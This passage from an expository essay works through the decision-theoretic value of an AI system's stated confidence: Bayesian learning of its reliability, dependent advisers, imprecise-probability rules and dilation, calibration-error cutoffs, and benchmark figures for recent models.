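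A single test question is sometimes worthless. A confident mistake divides the odds by three, so if r is 0.75 or more, no single result would make her stop using the system. If r is 1/3 or less, no single result would make her start. In either case, testing can help only if she plans to ask several questions.

The logarithms of the factors in the table add up over questions, so they are a convenient measure of evidence. If the system is informative, a scored question adds on average

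0.54 ln 1.29 − 0.06 ln 3 + 0.16 ln 0.57 + 0.24 ln 2 = 0.147 nats.

This equals the fall in uncertainty under the logarithmic score, because both measure how far the system's replies depart from random ones. Odds of 20 to 1 correspond to 3 nats, so a user who starts from even odds needs about 20 scored questions to reach them. If the system is random, each question adds 0.166 nats in the other direction, and she needs about 18. An earlier calculation took 36 outcomes, all of them high numbers, to confirm a single label. She needs fewer here partly because low numbers also count as evidence, and partly because she allows for only two kinds of system.

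These are averages, and single runs vary. After 20 questions to an informative system, the evidence has a mean of 2.9 nats and a standard deviation of 2.2, and about one time in ten she will still think the system is more likely to be random than informative.

Many users also see only the outcomes of answers they act on. A programmer who discards the commands with low numbers never finds out whether they would have worked, so she loses slightly more than half of the evidence and needs about 43 queries to reach 20 to 1. She may benefit from checking some of the discarded commands, because the outcome of a command with a low number provides more evidence about the system (0.192 nats) than the outcome of one with a high number (0.116 nats).

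A user who can check an answer only by acting on it can get stuck. Suppose r is 0.45. Acting on a high stated confidence has an expected loss of 0.05, so she declines, sees no outcome and leaves r at 0.45. If she acts once, the answer has a 79% chance of being right. A right answer would raise r to 0.513 and make each later query worth 0.0076. The average gain is therefore 0.006 per later query, so acting is worthwhile if she has at least nine of them. A Bayesian user counts this gain when she decides whether to act, and may for a time run commands even though she expects an immediate loss.

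### Perverse advisers

The same calculation covers an adviser that is worse than random. Suppose a system has its labels reversed, giving the low number to the 60% of answers that are right 90% of the time and the high number to the 40% that are right 40% of the time. A programmer who knows this acts on the answers with the low number and earns the full 0.30, much as Ahmed and Salow's punter bets against a bad tipster. In the log-odds example of Lindley and colleagues, she would expect the adviser to state log-odds of about −1 when the event is going to happen and 1 when it isn't, so the factor of 1.6 becomes −1.6 and a stated 67% leads her to a probability of 25%.

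Asking can lose its value when she doesn't know whether the labels are reversed. Let g be the probability that the system is the standard one rather than the reversed one. Acting on high numbers is worth 1.1g − 0.8 per case, and acting on low numbers is worth 0.3 − 1.1g. Both are negative when g is between 27% and 73%, so asking is worth nothing in that range, even though she knows the system has information worth 0.30. At g = 0.5, either reply leaves her estimate of the chance that the answer is right unchanged at 70%.

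This ignorance takes far fewer scored questions to resolve than doubt about whether the system is informative. Because the two kinds behave so differently, each scored question adds 0.71 nats of evidence on average, and about four questions move even odds to 20 to 1. At g = 0.5, one scored question raises the value of the next query from 0 to 0.058.

Wholly reversed AI systems are probably rare, but a system might be most confident on exactly the questions where its training data repeat a popular mistake. A user could rule this out by assuming that higher stated confidence never goes with a lower chance of being right. DeGroot and Fienberg report that Vardeman and Meeden call forecasters with this property semi-calibrated. This assumption is much weaker than calibration, since 98/85 and 75/30 both satisfy it, and it does not rule out a random system.

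### Errors shared with other sources

A user who doubts one system may ask another. Suppose a second system has the same record as the standard one and its errors are independent of the first's, meaning that among right answers, and likewise among wrong ones, one system's number doesn't help predict the other's. Both then give a high number in 43% of cases, and 97% of those answers are right. When the systems disagree, the answer has a 72% chance of being right, which is too low for the programmer to act on, so she acts only when both numbers are high. The second opinion raises her payoff by 0.069, from 0.30 to 0.369.

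If the second system makes exactly the same errors as the first, perhaps because both come from the same base model, its opinion is worth nothing. If it repeats the first system's reply half the time and is otherwise independent, its opinion is worth half as much as a fully independent one, or 0.034. Clemen and Winkler (1985) found in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that the value of each additional source can fall very quickly when the sources' errors are positively related, and that a group of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones.

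The size of the smaller number is easy to derive for numerical estimates. If J estimates have equal variance and every pair of errors has correlation c, the variance of their average is (1 + (J − 1)c)/J times that of a single estimate. An average of n independent estimates has 1/n of the variance of one, so the J dependent estimates are worth

n = J/(1 + (J − 1)c)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, ten sources are worth 1.8, and no number of sources is worth more than 2. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* draws the practical conclusion that consulting many experts often doesn't pay. Jacobs, in *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments*, argues for training experts in ways that keep their opinions relatively independent, or else for combining them by a method that allows for the dependence.

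If the programmer overlooks the dependence, she only pays for a second opinion she didn't need. The mistake is more serious for a user with λ = 19, whose threshold is 0.95. She wouldn't act on one high number, but if she believes that the two systems err independently, she will act on two and expect to earn 0.19 per case. If the systems are in fact copies, the second number adds no information. Both numbers are then high in 60% of cases, only 90% of those answers are right, and she loses an average of 0.60 per case.

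The user's own opinion can overlap with the system's in the same way. *Combining Expert Judgments*, which builds on Morris's framework, proves that, for continuous quantities, a decision-maker should multiply a calibrated expert's probabilities by her own and rescale the result. A user who applied this rule to the standard example would multiply her prior odds of 7 to 3 by the system's 9 to 1 and get 21 to 1, or 95.5%. The correct figure is 90%, because the system's number already reflects that 70% of its answers are right, and she has counted this twice. With a threshold of 0.95, she would act when she should not. *Calibration and the Aggregation of Probabilities* objects to an axiomatic version of the rule because it gives the decision-maker no way to express how her assessment depends on the expert's, and because calibrating the expert properly requires the modelling that the rule was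 supposed to spare her.

Two advisers can also be complements, like the two random bits in Chen and Waggoner's example. In DeGroot's example, two well-calibrated forecasters each say either 25% or 75%. Both say 25% on 1/16 of occasions, both say 75% on 9/16, and they disagree on the remaining 6/16. The event happens exactly when they agree, so only someone who hears both knows the outcome. To work out the value of a second opinion, a user therefore needs to know how often the two systems are wrong about the same questions, which she can't learn from their separate records.

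### When the user's opinion of the adviser is wrong

All these values depend on r, which is only the user's opinion. Suppose she believes r = 0.9 and the system is in fact random. She calculates that asking is worth 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, acts on every high number, and is right 70% of the time. Her real average is 0.6 × (0.7 − 0.3 × 4) = −0.30. She can't detect this loss from the calculation, because the value it gives is never negative for any r.

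A Bayesian can reply that she may have been unlucky. If nine in ten of the systems she feels 90% sure about are informative, she gains 0.30 from each of those and loses 0.30 on the tenth, which averages to the 0.24 she calculated. This reply is good if she has experience with many systems and her opinions of them have proved accurate, but poor if her 0.9 came from a product announcement or the system's fluent writing. If only 40% of such systems were informative, users like her would expect to gain 0.24 per case but would lose 0.06 on average.

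She will also correct the mistake eventually, provided she keeps score. Odds of 9 to 1 are 2.2 nats, and a random system supplies 0.166 nats of evidence against itself per scored question, so on average the evidence brings her back to even odds after about 13 questions. By then she has lost about 4, or four hours. If she sees only the outcomes of the commands she runs, it takes about 24 questions and costs her about 7. She never corrects it if she gave the random kind a probability of zero, or if she scores the system on questions that are easier for it than the ones she needs answered. (How much data real systems require, and whether their errors stay put long enough to learn, are empirical questions.)

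Choosing a low r to be safe can also lose value. A programmer who believes r = 0.4 ignores the system, and if it is informative she forgoes 0.30 per case, the same amount the overconfident user loses. The two losses are equal only because λ is 4. At λ = 7, trusting an informative system gains 0.12 and trusting a random one loses 0.84, so she should act on a high number only if r is above 0.875. She would then ignore the system at r = 0.85 and use it at r = 0.9, and few people could say which of the two describes their opinion of a new AI model.

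Some users would therefore rather not name a single r. The best-known alternative is to give an upper and a lower probability. DeGroot criticized this approach, observing that someone who finds it too difficult to specify one precise number then has to specify two.

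## The view that unknown reliability calls for guarding against the worst case

DeGroot's objection loses some of its force when a user knows nothing about a system, because she can set her two numbers to 0 and 1 without much thought. Some decision theorists think users are often in this position with a new AI system, or with a familiar one on a new kind of task. Without a record to go on, a user could only guess at a single probability that the system is informative, and that guess would determine whether she acts. They advise her to keep every probability she can't rule out and choose a policy that does tolerably well under all of them.

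### The case against averaging

If a user without evidence gives equal weight to each possibility, the value of asking depends on how she lists the possibilities, even though she knows no more about the system under one list than another. If the programmer lists an informative system and a random one, the probability r that the system is informative is 1/2, and asking is worth nothing to her. If she lists an informative and calibrated system, an informative but overconfident one and a random one, r is 2/3 and asking is worth 0.10.

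Outcomes will correct a Bayesian's starting probability only if they carry information about what she is unsure of, so she can't always reply that the starting probability hardly matters. *Total Evidence and Learning with Imprecise Probabilities* (Gong, Kadane and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a survey about smoking. Smokers may be less willing to respond, and the responses reveal little or nothing about how much less willing they are. A researcher's estimate of how many people smoke may then depend heavily on her prior for that willingness, which the data can't correct. A programmer who never sees how her discarded commands would have turned out is in a similar position.

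The usual alternative is to use a set of probabilities, where the user holds a definite opinion only if every probability in the set agrees. If r could be anything from 0 to 1 in the two-kinds example, an answer with a high number has a 70% to 90% chance of being right, and one with a low number has a 40% to 70% chance. The programmer is still sure that she should decline after a low number, because the whole range is below her threshold of 80%. After a high number, the range includes values above and below 80%, so she needs another rule to decide.

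### Worst-case payoff and worst-case regret

One such rule, called gamma-maximin, is to choose the policy whose lowest expected payoff is highest. The other is to minimise worst-case regret, where regret is the payoff lost compared with the best policy for the actual situation. The table shows both rules applied to the programmer's policies for high numbers.

| Policy | Payoff if informative | Payoff if random | Worst-case payoff | Worst-case regret |
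|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act on every high number | 0.30 | −0.30 | −0.30 | 0.30 |
| Act on half of them | 0.15 | −0.15 | −0.15 | 0.15 |
| Ignore the system | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |

If she maximizes her worst-case payoff, she ignores the system, and the query is worth 0. To minimize her worst-case regret, she instead acts on half of the high answers, for instance by tossing a coin. If she acts on a share a of them, her regret is 0.30a when the system is random and 0.30(1 − a) when it is informative. The larger of these is smallest at a = 1/2, where her regret is 0.15 in either case. Acting on all of the high answers or none of them could leave her with a regret of 0.30.

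How often she acts when the system reports high confidence depends on the stakes. At λ = 7, where trusting the system gains 0.12 or loses 0.84, she acts on one such report in eight, and her regret is at most 0.105.

The worst-case payoff rule leaves out what she might gain. Suppose she learns enough to narrow r to between 0.4 and 0.9. Acting on every high number would then be worth between −0.06 and 0.24 per case, but under this rule she would still decline them all because she could lose 0.06 per case. If she minimized worst-case regret instead, she would act on 80% of them, and her regret would be at most 0.048 per case.

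A Bayesian will object to the coin toss because, for any particular r except 0.5, either acting on all of the high answers or acting on none is better than acting on half. At r = 0.5, every policy is worth the same. The regret-minimising user can answer that she is protecting herself against having the wrong r. The coin toss also helps if she sees outcomes only when she acts. She then collects evidence about the system from half of the high answers, whereas a user who maximises her worst-case payoff collects none and so never has a reason to change her mind.

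Both rules matter less if she can check the answers. Suppose testing a command lowers her payoff by 0.5. The system is right 70% of the time whichever kind it is, so testing every command earns her an expected 0.20 in either case. No other policy has as good a worst case, so a user who goes by worst-case payoff tests everything and doesn't need the stated confidence.

### How free information can have negative value

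In the two-kinds example, a cautious user neither gains nor loses by asking, but in other cases she loses. Suppose the programmer already thinks a command has an 85% chance of being right, so running it is worth 5 × 0.85 − 4 = 0.25. She can ask a new system for its confidence, and it will reply with one of two equally likely numbers. The command is more likely to be right after one reply than after the other, but she doesn't know which is which or how large the difference is. Either reply could raise or lower the probability by up to 0.15.

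After either reply, the probability that the command is right lies between 0.70 and 1.00, and running it is worth between −0.50 and 1. If she goes by worst-case payoff, she declines. She would have run the command if she hadn't asked, so asking lowers her expected payoff by 0.25. Because she can foresee this, she should be willing to give up almost 15 minutes to avoid hearing a free reply. If she instead minimises worst-case regret after the reply, she runs the command two times in three and earns 0.167 on average, so asking still lowers her expected payoff by 0.083, or five minutes.

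This widening is called dilation. Pedersen and Wheeler, in *Dilation, Disintegrations, and Delayed Decisions*, say it occurs when the range of probabilities after the evidence strictly contains the range before it, whatever the evidence turns out to be. They trace it to uncertainty about dependence, which here means that the programmer doesn't know how the reply is related to the correctness of the command. Hearing the reply makes that ignorance relevant to her decision.

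Gong and colleagues find dilation in the Monty Hall problem. A prize is behind one of three doors, and a contestant picks door A, which has a 1/3 chance of hiding it. The host then opens one of the other doors, never the one with the prize. If the prize is behind A, he can open either B or C, and he opens B with some probability x that the contestant doesn't know. When he opens B, the probability that the prize is behind A becomes

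(x/3)/(x/3 + 1/3) = x/(1 + x),

which could be anything from 0 to 1/2. The same range results if he opens C. The contestant's precise 1/3 has dilated because she doesn't know the host's habits, much as a user may not know an AI system's habits in reporting confidence.

The contestant isn't harmed, though, because switching to the remaining door gives her at least a 1/2 chance of winning, up from her original 1/3. Dilation does harm only when the wider range crosses a decision threshold. If the AI's reply could shift the programmer's 85% by at most four points, she would run the command after either reply and lose nothing.

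### Bradley and Steele's analysis

The main example in Bradley and Steele's *Can free evidence be bad?* has ten black and ten white marbles divided between two urns, ten to an urn, in unknown proportions. A fair coin picks the urn, and someone draws a marble from it. Before anyone learns which urn was picked, a bet that gains 3 on black and loses 1 on white has an expected payoff of 1. Once a person learns which urn it is, the chance of black could be anything from 0 to 1, and the bet's worst-case expected payoff is −1. Someone who goes by the worst case would then refuse the bet, so she would pay up to 1 not to learn.

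Good's theorem seems to rule this out, since it holds for each probability in the set individually. Bradley and Steele explain what goes wrong by picturing the set as a committee. In the programmer's case, each member has a definite view of what the two replies mean. A member who thinks they shift the probability by the full 0.15 would run the command after the good reply, decline after the bad one and earn 0.50 on average, so he would value asking at 0.25. No member would value asking below 0 if he alone could decide afterwards. But the whole committee decides, and under the worst-case rule its most pessimistic member prevails after either reply. Every member can foresee that the committee will decline, so they all vote against asking.

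One remedy is to change the decision rule. Bradley and Steele favour maximality, which excludes an option only if another has a higher expected payoff under every probability in the set. After either reply, running the command is better than declining under some probabilities in the set and worse under others, so both are permissible. Before the reply, the member who believes in the full shift expects asking to yield anything from −0.25 to 0.50, depending on which permissible choices the committee makes, while not asking yields 0.25. Neither is clearly better, so the user may ask or not. Bradley and Steele prove that asking is always permissible under this rule. The choices a given member thinks best are always among the permissible ones, and by Good's theorem those choices make asking at least as good as not asking.

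Maximality still permits a user to pay a small fee to avoid free evidence, but never requires her to. Bradley and Steele argue that no plausible rule for sets of probabilities does better, but Pedersen and Wheeler describe one that apparently does. With their rule, the user keeps the options that are best under at least one probability in her set, then chooses among them using the least informative probability distribution. In the programmer's case, that distribution treats the reply as irrelevant, so she stays at 85%, runs the command and loses nothing by asking. However, someone who settles every open question with a single distribution acts much like a Bayesian with that distribution as her prior, so it's unclear what she gains from having the set. Maximality has a different weakness as practical advice. In the two-kinds example, it permits the programmer either to act on high numbers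 or to ignore them, so it doesn't help her decide.

Another remedy is to commit to a plan before asking. If the programmer resolves to run the command whatever the system replies, her expected payoff is 0.25 whichever reply is the good sign, because the shifts cancel out. No plan has a better worst case, so asking is worth 0 to her rather than −0.25. The plan is hard to keep, though, because after the reply the worst-case rule favours declining. Bradley and Steele compare someone in her position to Odysseus, who would have liked to stay on board without being tied up while he heard the sirens, but knew that he would jump. They think she should treat her later choice as something she can predict but not control. Odysseus had himself tied to the mast, and the programmer could use a script that runs the command automatically. Without such a constraint, she should expect to decline.

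### Valuing evidence as trust in one's informed self

Molinari (2023), in *Trust the Evidence*, proposes a different account, on which a person values evidence if she defers to the opinions she would have after learning it. Reflection, applied to ranges, would require her to adopt now the range of probabilities she expects to have later, but dilation makes that absurd. In one example, Jack paints over the faces of a fair coin. He writes a claim on the heads side if it is true and on the tails side if it is false, and writes its negation on the other side. An observer who knows nothing about the claim sees the coin land with the claim facing up. The coin has landed heads exactly if the claim is true, so her probability for heads now ranges from 0 to 1. The same would happen if the negation faced up, so she could predict this range before the toss, but it would be strange to conclude that she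 shouldn't have given a fair coin a 50% chance of heads.

Molinari's principle, Strong Total Trust, relies only on definite preferences. Suppose a person must choose between two options and is also offered a box, which contains the second option if every probability in her later set favours it, and the first option otherwise. She trusts her later self if, for every such choice, she definitely prefers the box to the first option whenever it might contain the second. Molinari proves that anyone who updates each probability in her set by conditioning trusts her later self in this sense, even when her probabilities dilate.

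The programmer's first option is to run the command, and her second is to decline. After either reply, some of her probabilities favour running it, so the box always contains "run" and is worth the same 0.25 as before. If she kept to her original choice unless the reply definitely overturned it, she would lose nothing by asking. But the worst-case rule leads her to decline without a definite preference for declining, and the proof does not rule out that loss. Molinari acknowledges that supporters of gamma-maximin may find this notion of preference inadequate, but thinks there are independent reasons to reject their rule.

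Pedersen and Wheeler doubt that accepting free information is a general requirement of rationality, because the arguments for it assume a good deal about a person's future beliefs, preferences and strategies. They may be right about a person who can't do better than a worst-case rule. But their argument gives the programmer little reason to adopt such a rule, since under it she would pay to avoid replies that she could ignore.

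### A threshold that allows for calibration error

A user may have an idea of how large a system's errors could be even if she doesn't know what kind of system it is. If she acts when the system's stated confidence is above a cutoff j, her regret is what she loses compared with using the best cutoff in hindsight. In *Decision-Making under Miscalibration*, Rothblum and Yona (2022) find the j that minimises worst-case regret over all systems and populations whose calibration error is at most α.

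Suppose first that α limits the gap between the stated number and the true frequency at every number. For a user with a high threshold t, the best cutoff is

- t, if α is at most 1 − t
- 2t − (1 − α), if α is between 1 − t and 2(1 − t)
- 1, meaning that she never acts, if α is larger still.

For example, if the programmer has t = 0.8 and α = 0.1, the true frequency for answers given just over 80% could be anywhere from 70% to 90%. She could lose 0.5 per answer on average by acting on them, or forgo the same amount by declining them. The two risks balance, so she keeps her cutoff at 0.8. If α is 0.3, the true frequency at 80% could be as low as 50%, for a loss of 1.5, but it can't be higher than 100%, for a forgone gain of 1. She has to raise her cutoff to restore the balance, and the formula gives 1.6 − 0.7 = 0.9. At that cutoff, the true frequency could be anywhere from 60% to 100%, and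 her regret is at most 1 whether she acts or declines.

Going by worst-case payoff, she would act only if the stated number minus α was at least 0.8, so even an α of 0.1 would raise her cutoff to 0.9.

Rothblum and Yona also solve the case in which α limits only the average gap. The cutoff again stays at t while α is at most 1 − t. For larger α, it is αt/(1 − t), or αλ, capped at 1. With α = 0.22, the programmer's cutoff is 0.22 × 4 = 0.88. A limit on the average gap allows large errors on a small share of the answers. A system could state 88% for a quarter of its answers, all of them wrong, and state accurate confidence for the rest. She would then lose 0.25 × 4 = 1 per case by acting on the 88% answers. The system could also state 88% for every answer and always be right, and she would then forgo 1 per case by declining. These two risks are equal at a cutoff of 0.88.

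This version works well on the 98/85 adviser from the earlier sections, with which a user who takes its numbers at face value loses 0.50 per case. The adviser's average gap is 0.228, so the programmer's cutoff rises to 0.91. She acts on 98%, declines on 85% and earns the full 0.30. She is somewhat lucky, because she would act on both numbers if α were below about 0.21 and on neither if it were above 0.245. If she used the adviser's largest gap, 0.45, in the other formula, she would never act and would earn nothing.

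The window narrows as the stakes rise. With λ = 99, the cutoff stays at 0.99 for an average gap of up to 0.01, but once the gap reaches 0.0102, the user should never act. Whether she takes the AI's stated confidence at face value or ignores it therefore depends on a difference in α too small for anyone to measure.

The same reasoning lowers the cutoff when failing to act does more harm than acting needlessly. A doctor with a cheap and safe treatment might treat anyone whose risk is above 5%. If any stated risk could be off by seven percentage points, the best cutoff is 3%.

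Rothblum and Yona tested the cutoffs on records of 2,159 patients with traumatic brain injury, 23% of whom died within six months. They fitted a standard statistical model to predict these deaths. Cutoffs based on the model's average calibration error brought a small gain over the usual threshold, but those based on its largest error often made decisions worse. Allowing for error helped when the model was trained on few patients, but assuming too large an α did harm when it was trained on more. They also trained a model without data on which patients had suffered from a lack of oxygen. The model was much less well calibrated for those patients, and at some thresholds using its predictions was worse than using none. A cutoff based on an average gap of 0.2 removed almost all of that harm. This is encouraging for users who face new kinds of cases, but they have to choose α before they see the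 outcomes.

### Acting on a partial guarantee

A provider may be able to promise something about its system's errors without promising full calibration. Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts*, ask how a cautious user should act on such a promise. She considers every way in which the true frequencies could depend on the stated numbers without breaking the promise, and chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected payoff. If q(s) is the possible true frequency at the stated number s, and a(s) is 1 when she acts and 0 when she declines, her rule is

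choose a to maximise min_q Σ P(s) · a(s) · (1 + λ)(q(s) − t).

Under a promise of full calibration, q(s) must equal s, and she takes the numbers at face value. With no promise, q could be anything, and she ignores them. Kiyani and colleagues prove that her caution disappears as soon as the promise includes decision calibration for her own decision, rather than fading gradually as the promise gets stronger. Their version of decision calibration requires the average stated confidence to equal the share of answers that are right, both among the answers that a user who took the numbers at face value would act on and among those that such a user would decline.

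When the choice is between acting and declining, no policy has a better worst case than taking the stated confidence at face value. A face-value user's payoff depends only on how many answers she acts on and what share of them are right. Decision calibration fixes that share, so her payoff is the same for every permitted q. One permitted q makes all the stated confidences exactly correct, and no policy does better than hers under that q. Any other policy's worst case is therefore no better than her payoff.

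Suppose a system states 95% confidence for 30% of its answers and 81% for another 30%, and 88% of these answers taken together are right, as decision calibration requires. The answers given 81% might be right only 76% of the time, which is below the programmer's threshold. Or the answers given 95% might be right only 76% of the time and those given 81% always right. She earns 0.24 per case in either situation if she acts on both groups. If she declined the answers given 81% as a precaution, she would lose 0.06 per case in the second situation.

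Weaker calibration guarantees still leave room for caution. Many recalibration methods sort the stated confidences into bins and ensure only that the average confidence in each bin matches the share of correct answers. Kiyani and colleagues show that the user should then replace each stated confidence with its bin's average. If the average for the bin from 70% to 90% is 82%, the programmer acts on every answer in it, including one given 72%. If the average is 78%, she declines every answer in it, including one given 88%. With a single bin, she knows only the system's overall accuracy, so the stated confidence doesn't help her decide which answers to act on.

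Kiyani and colleagues also tested their rule with a guarantee weaker than decision calibration. They trained small neural networks to predict demand for rental bikes and house values in California, and the user chose one of three levels of staffing or investment. Because of how the networks were trained, their errors should be roughly uncorrelated with their predictions, and the robust rule relied only on this lack of correlation. The table gives the average payoffs.

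| Task and test outcomes | Face value | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Bikes, ordinary outcomes | 0.474 | 0.463 |
| Bikes, worst case for face value | 0.393 | 0.412 |
| Bikes, worst case for the robust rule | 0.402 | 0.410 |
| Houses, ordinary outcomes | 0.216 | 0.207 |
| Houses, worst case for face value | 0.155 | 0.166 |
| Houses, worst case for the robust rule | 0.160 | 0.164 |

The robust rule loses little under ordinary conditions and gains little in bad ones. Suppose the only possibilities were ordinary outcomes and the worst case for taking the stated confidence at face value. The robust rule would then do better on average than face value only if the worst case had a probability above about 37% for the bikes and 45% for the houses.

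The bad conditions were also artificial. Kiyani and colleagues constructed them so that the errors remained uncorrelated with the predictions, whereas a real change of task can invalidate a guarantee entirely. The programmer with harder questions relied on a provider's certificate and acted on answers given 90% when only 72% of them were right. He would also have acted on them under the robust rule, since the provider had certified full calibration. Rothblum and Yona's cutoffs wouldn't have stopped him either, even if he had known exactly how large the system's errors were on his questions. The average gap was 0.214 and the largest 0.24, which give cutoffs of 0.86 and 0.84, both below 90%. Going by worst-case payoff with the same figures, he would have declined, but he would also have declined every answer from a system that was right much more often than its stated confidence implied.

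## Whether stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones

All the views so far depend on the AI system giving different confidence numbers to right and wrong answers. If 70% of its answers are right at every confidence level, the programmer can't benefit from the numbers by recalibrating them, moving her cutoff or relying on a provider's guarantee.

### Measuring separation with AUROC

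The usual measure of informativeness is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Random confidence numbers would give an AUROC of 0.5, and an AUROC of 1 means every right answer has a higher number than every wrong one. The 72% and 55% that Damani and colleagues found on HotpotQA were AUROCs.

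In the standard example, the system gives the higher of its two confidence numbers to 77.1% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. If we pair a random right answer with a random wrong one, the right answer has the higher number in 0.771 × 0.8 = 61.7% of pairs, and the two tie in another 33.7%. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is 0.786. It would be the same if the two numbers were 98 and 85, 98 and 60, or 75 and 30, because AUROC depends only on how the answers are ranked.

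Like the Brier score, AUROC can mislead a user with particular stakes. Suppose one system, right 70% of the time, gives a high number to a fifth of its right answers and to none of its wrong ones. Its AUROC is only 0.6, but the programmer can safely act on 14% of answers, for an expected gain of 0.14. Another system, also right 70% of the time, gives a low number to 40% of its wrong answers and to none of its right ones. Its AUROC is 0.7, but only 79.5% of its high-number answers are right, just below her threshold of 0.8, so she gains nothing by asking.

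For a rough conversion, suppose that the confidence numbers for right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width on some scale, and that the programmer knows how often answers given with each number are right. If 70% of answers are right and λ = 4, asking is worth the following.

| AUROC | Value of asking |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.01 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.37 |
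| 1.0 | 0.70 |

An AUROC of 0.6 is better than chance but is worth about half a minute of her hour. The standard system does better than the table suggests for its AUROC (0.30 instead of 0.19) because one of its two groups of answers lies well above her threshold and the other well below it.

### Figures for recent models

*Confidence Comes from Experience* (September 2026) gives the AUROC of stated confidence for four models on three sets of results, along with the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy.

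| Model | AUROC, first set | Gap | AUROC, second set | Gap | AUROC, third set | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.851 | 0.025 | 0.696 | 0.059 | 0.670 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 0.814 | 0.087 | 0.666 | 0.256 | 0.712 | 0.316 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.809 | 0.076 | 0.659 | 0.222 | 0.748 | 0.159 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.785 | 0.117 | 0.639 | 0.314 | 0.617 | 0.391 |

Stated confidence carries some information in every case, but how much depends at least as much on the task as on the model. By the rough conversion, Sonnet's confidence would be worth about 0.29 to the programmer on the first set and less than 0.09 on the third. Sonnet has by far the smallest gap on the third set, but Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen order their answers better, so a user with a good record of past answers might prefer either of them.

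Other tests gave lower figures. *When Words Fall Short* (September 2026) reports AUROCs on mathematics of 0.686 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 0.638 for GPT-5 mini and 0.584 for Claude Haiku 4.5. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, June 2026) reports values from 0.51 to 0.77 across eight models and four sets of questions. One model, Gemma 4 31B, answered "100" more than 98% of the time on one set when asked for a number from 0 to 100, so its stated confidence could barely separate right answers from wrong ones on that set.

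A high AUROC is also easier to get on a mixed test. If half the questions are school arithmetic and half are research mathematics, a system can score well just by stating higher confidence on the arithmetic. Its stated confidence will be less useful to someone whose questions are all of one kind.

*ConfidenceBench* (July 2026) reports Brier penalties and accuracy instead of AUROC, but these figures provide part of the same information. Subtracting a model's penalty from p(1 − p), where p is its overall accuracy, gives the value of asking for someone who uses its stated confidence unchanged. Adding the square of the average gap between confidence and accuracy then gives a lower limit for the informativeness term, because an average of squares is never less than the square of the average.

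| Model | Accuracy | Brier penalty | Value of asking, Brier | Informativeness, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.079 | 0.084 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.040 | 0.047 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.145 | 0.069 | 0.078 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.149 | 0.041 | 0.061 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.8% | 0.183 | 0.024 | 0.036 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | −0.007 | 0.022 |
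| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | −0.120 | 0 |

The first two models tie on the Brier penalty, but more of Gemini's result comes from its higher accuracy, and asking Opus for its confidence is worth about twice as much as asking Gemini. For comparison, the standard example has an informativeness of 0.06. The three Sonnet models improve steadily from 4 to 4.6, so progress has been quick in at least one family. But a user who takes Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's confidence at face value does much worse than one who knows only its average accuracy.

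### Humanity's Last Exam

Hard questions are a severe test of stated confidence because most answers are wrong, and a user with high stakes needs to find the few that are safe to act on. In Wang and colleagues' RiskEval test, models earned the following average payoffs on Humanity's Last Exam, with and without the rule that enforced the action threshold t. The averages cover penalties λ from 10 to 100, and each payoff is divided by 1 + λ, so a right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t.

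| Model | Average stated confidence | Model decides | Threshold enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.888 | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.847 | −0.775 | −0.462 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (thinking) | 0.761 | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.670 | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.506 | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| Declining everything | | 0 | 0 |

GPT-5 nano seems to gain the most from the rule, but mainly because its stated confidence is low. Its confidence averages about 0.5 and rarely reaches the threshold, which is at least 0.909 at these penalties, so enforcing the rule means declining almost every question. Wang and colleagues used 128 questions for each penalty, so a payoff of −0.004 corresponds to roughly one confident mistake in every two runs. Gemini 3 Flash passed the threshold much more often, and on at least 17% of all questions it gave a wrong answer with confidence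 above the threshold.

Stated confidence can carry information despite these losses. Wang and colleagues also discarded each model's least confident answers step by step and averaged the accuracy of the answers that remained at each step. If stated confidence were uninformative, this average would equal the model's overall accuracy. For Gemini 3 Flash, the average was 53%, while its stated confidence and calibration error imply an overall accuracy of about 39%. Its stated confidence therefore did separate right answers from wrong ones, but the answers above the threshold were right far less often than a user with λ of 10 or more needs. For GPT-4.1 mini, the average was 5% and the implied accuracy about 7%, which suggests no useful separation.

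On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, enforcing the threshold at the same penalties left three models very slightly above zero, the best at 0.007. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, nine of the ten models ended above zero, but those nine had also done so when they decided for themselves whether to answer. Enforcing the threshold on GSM8K raised a model's result by at most 0.019 and lowered GPT-5 nano's by 0.003. GPT-5 nano was right on about 97% of the problems but stated an average confidence of 81%, so the threshold made it decline almost all of them.

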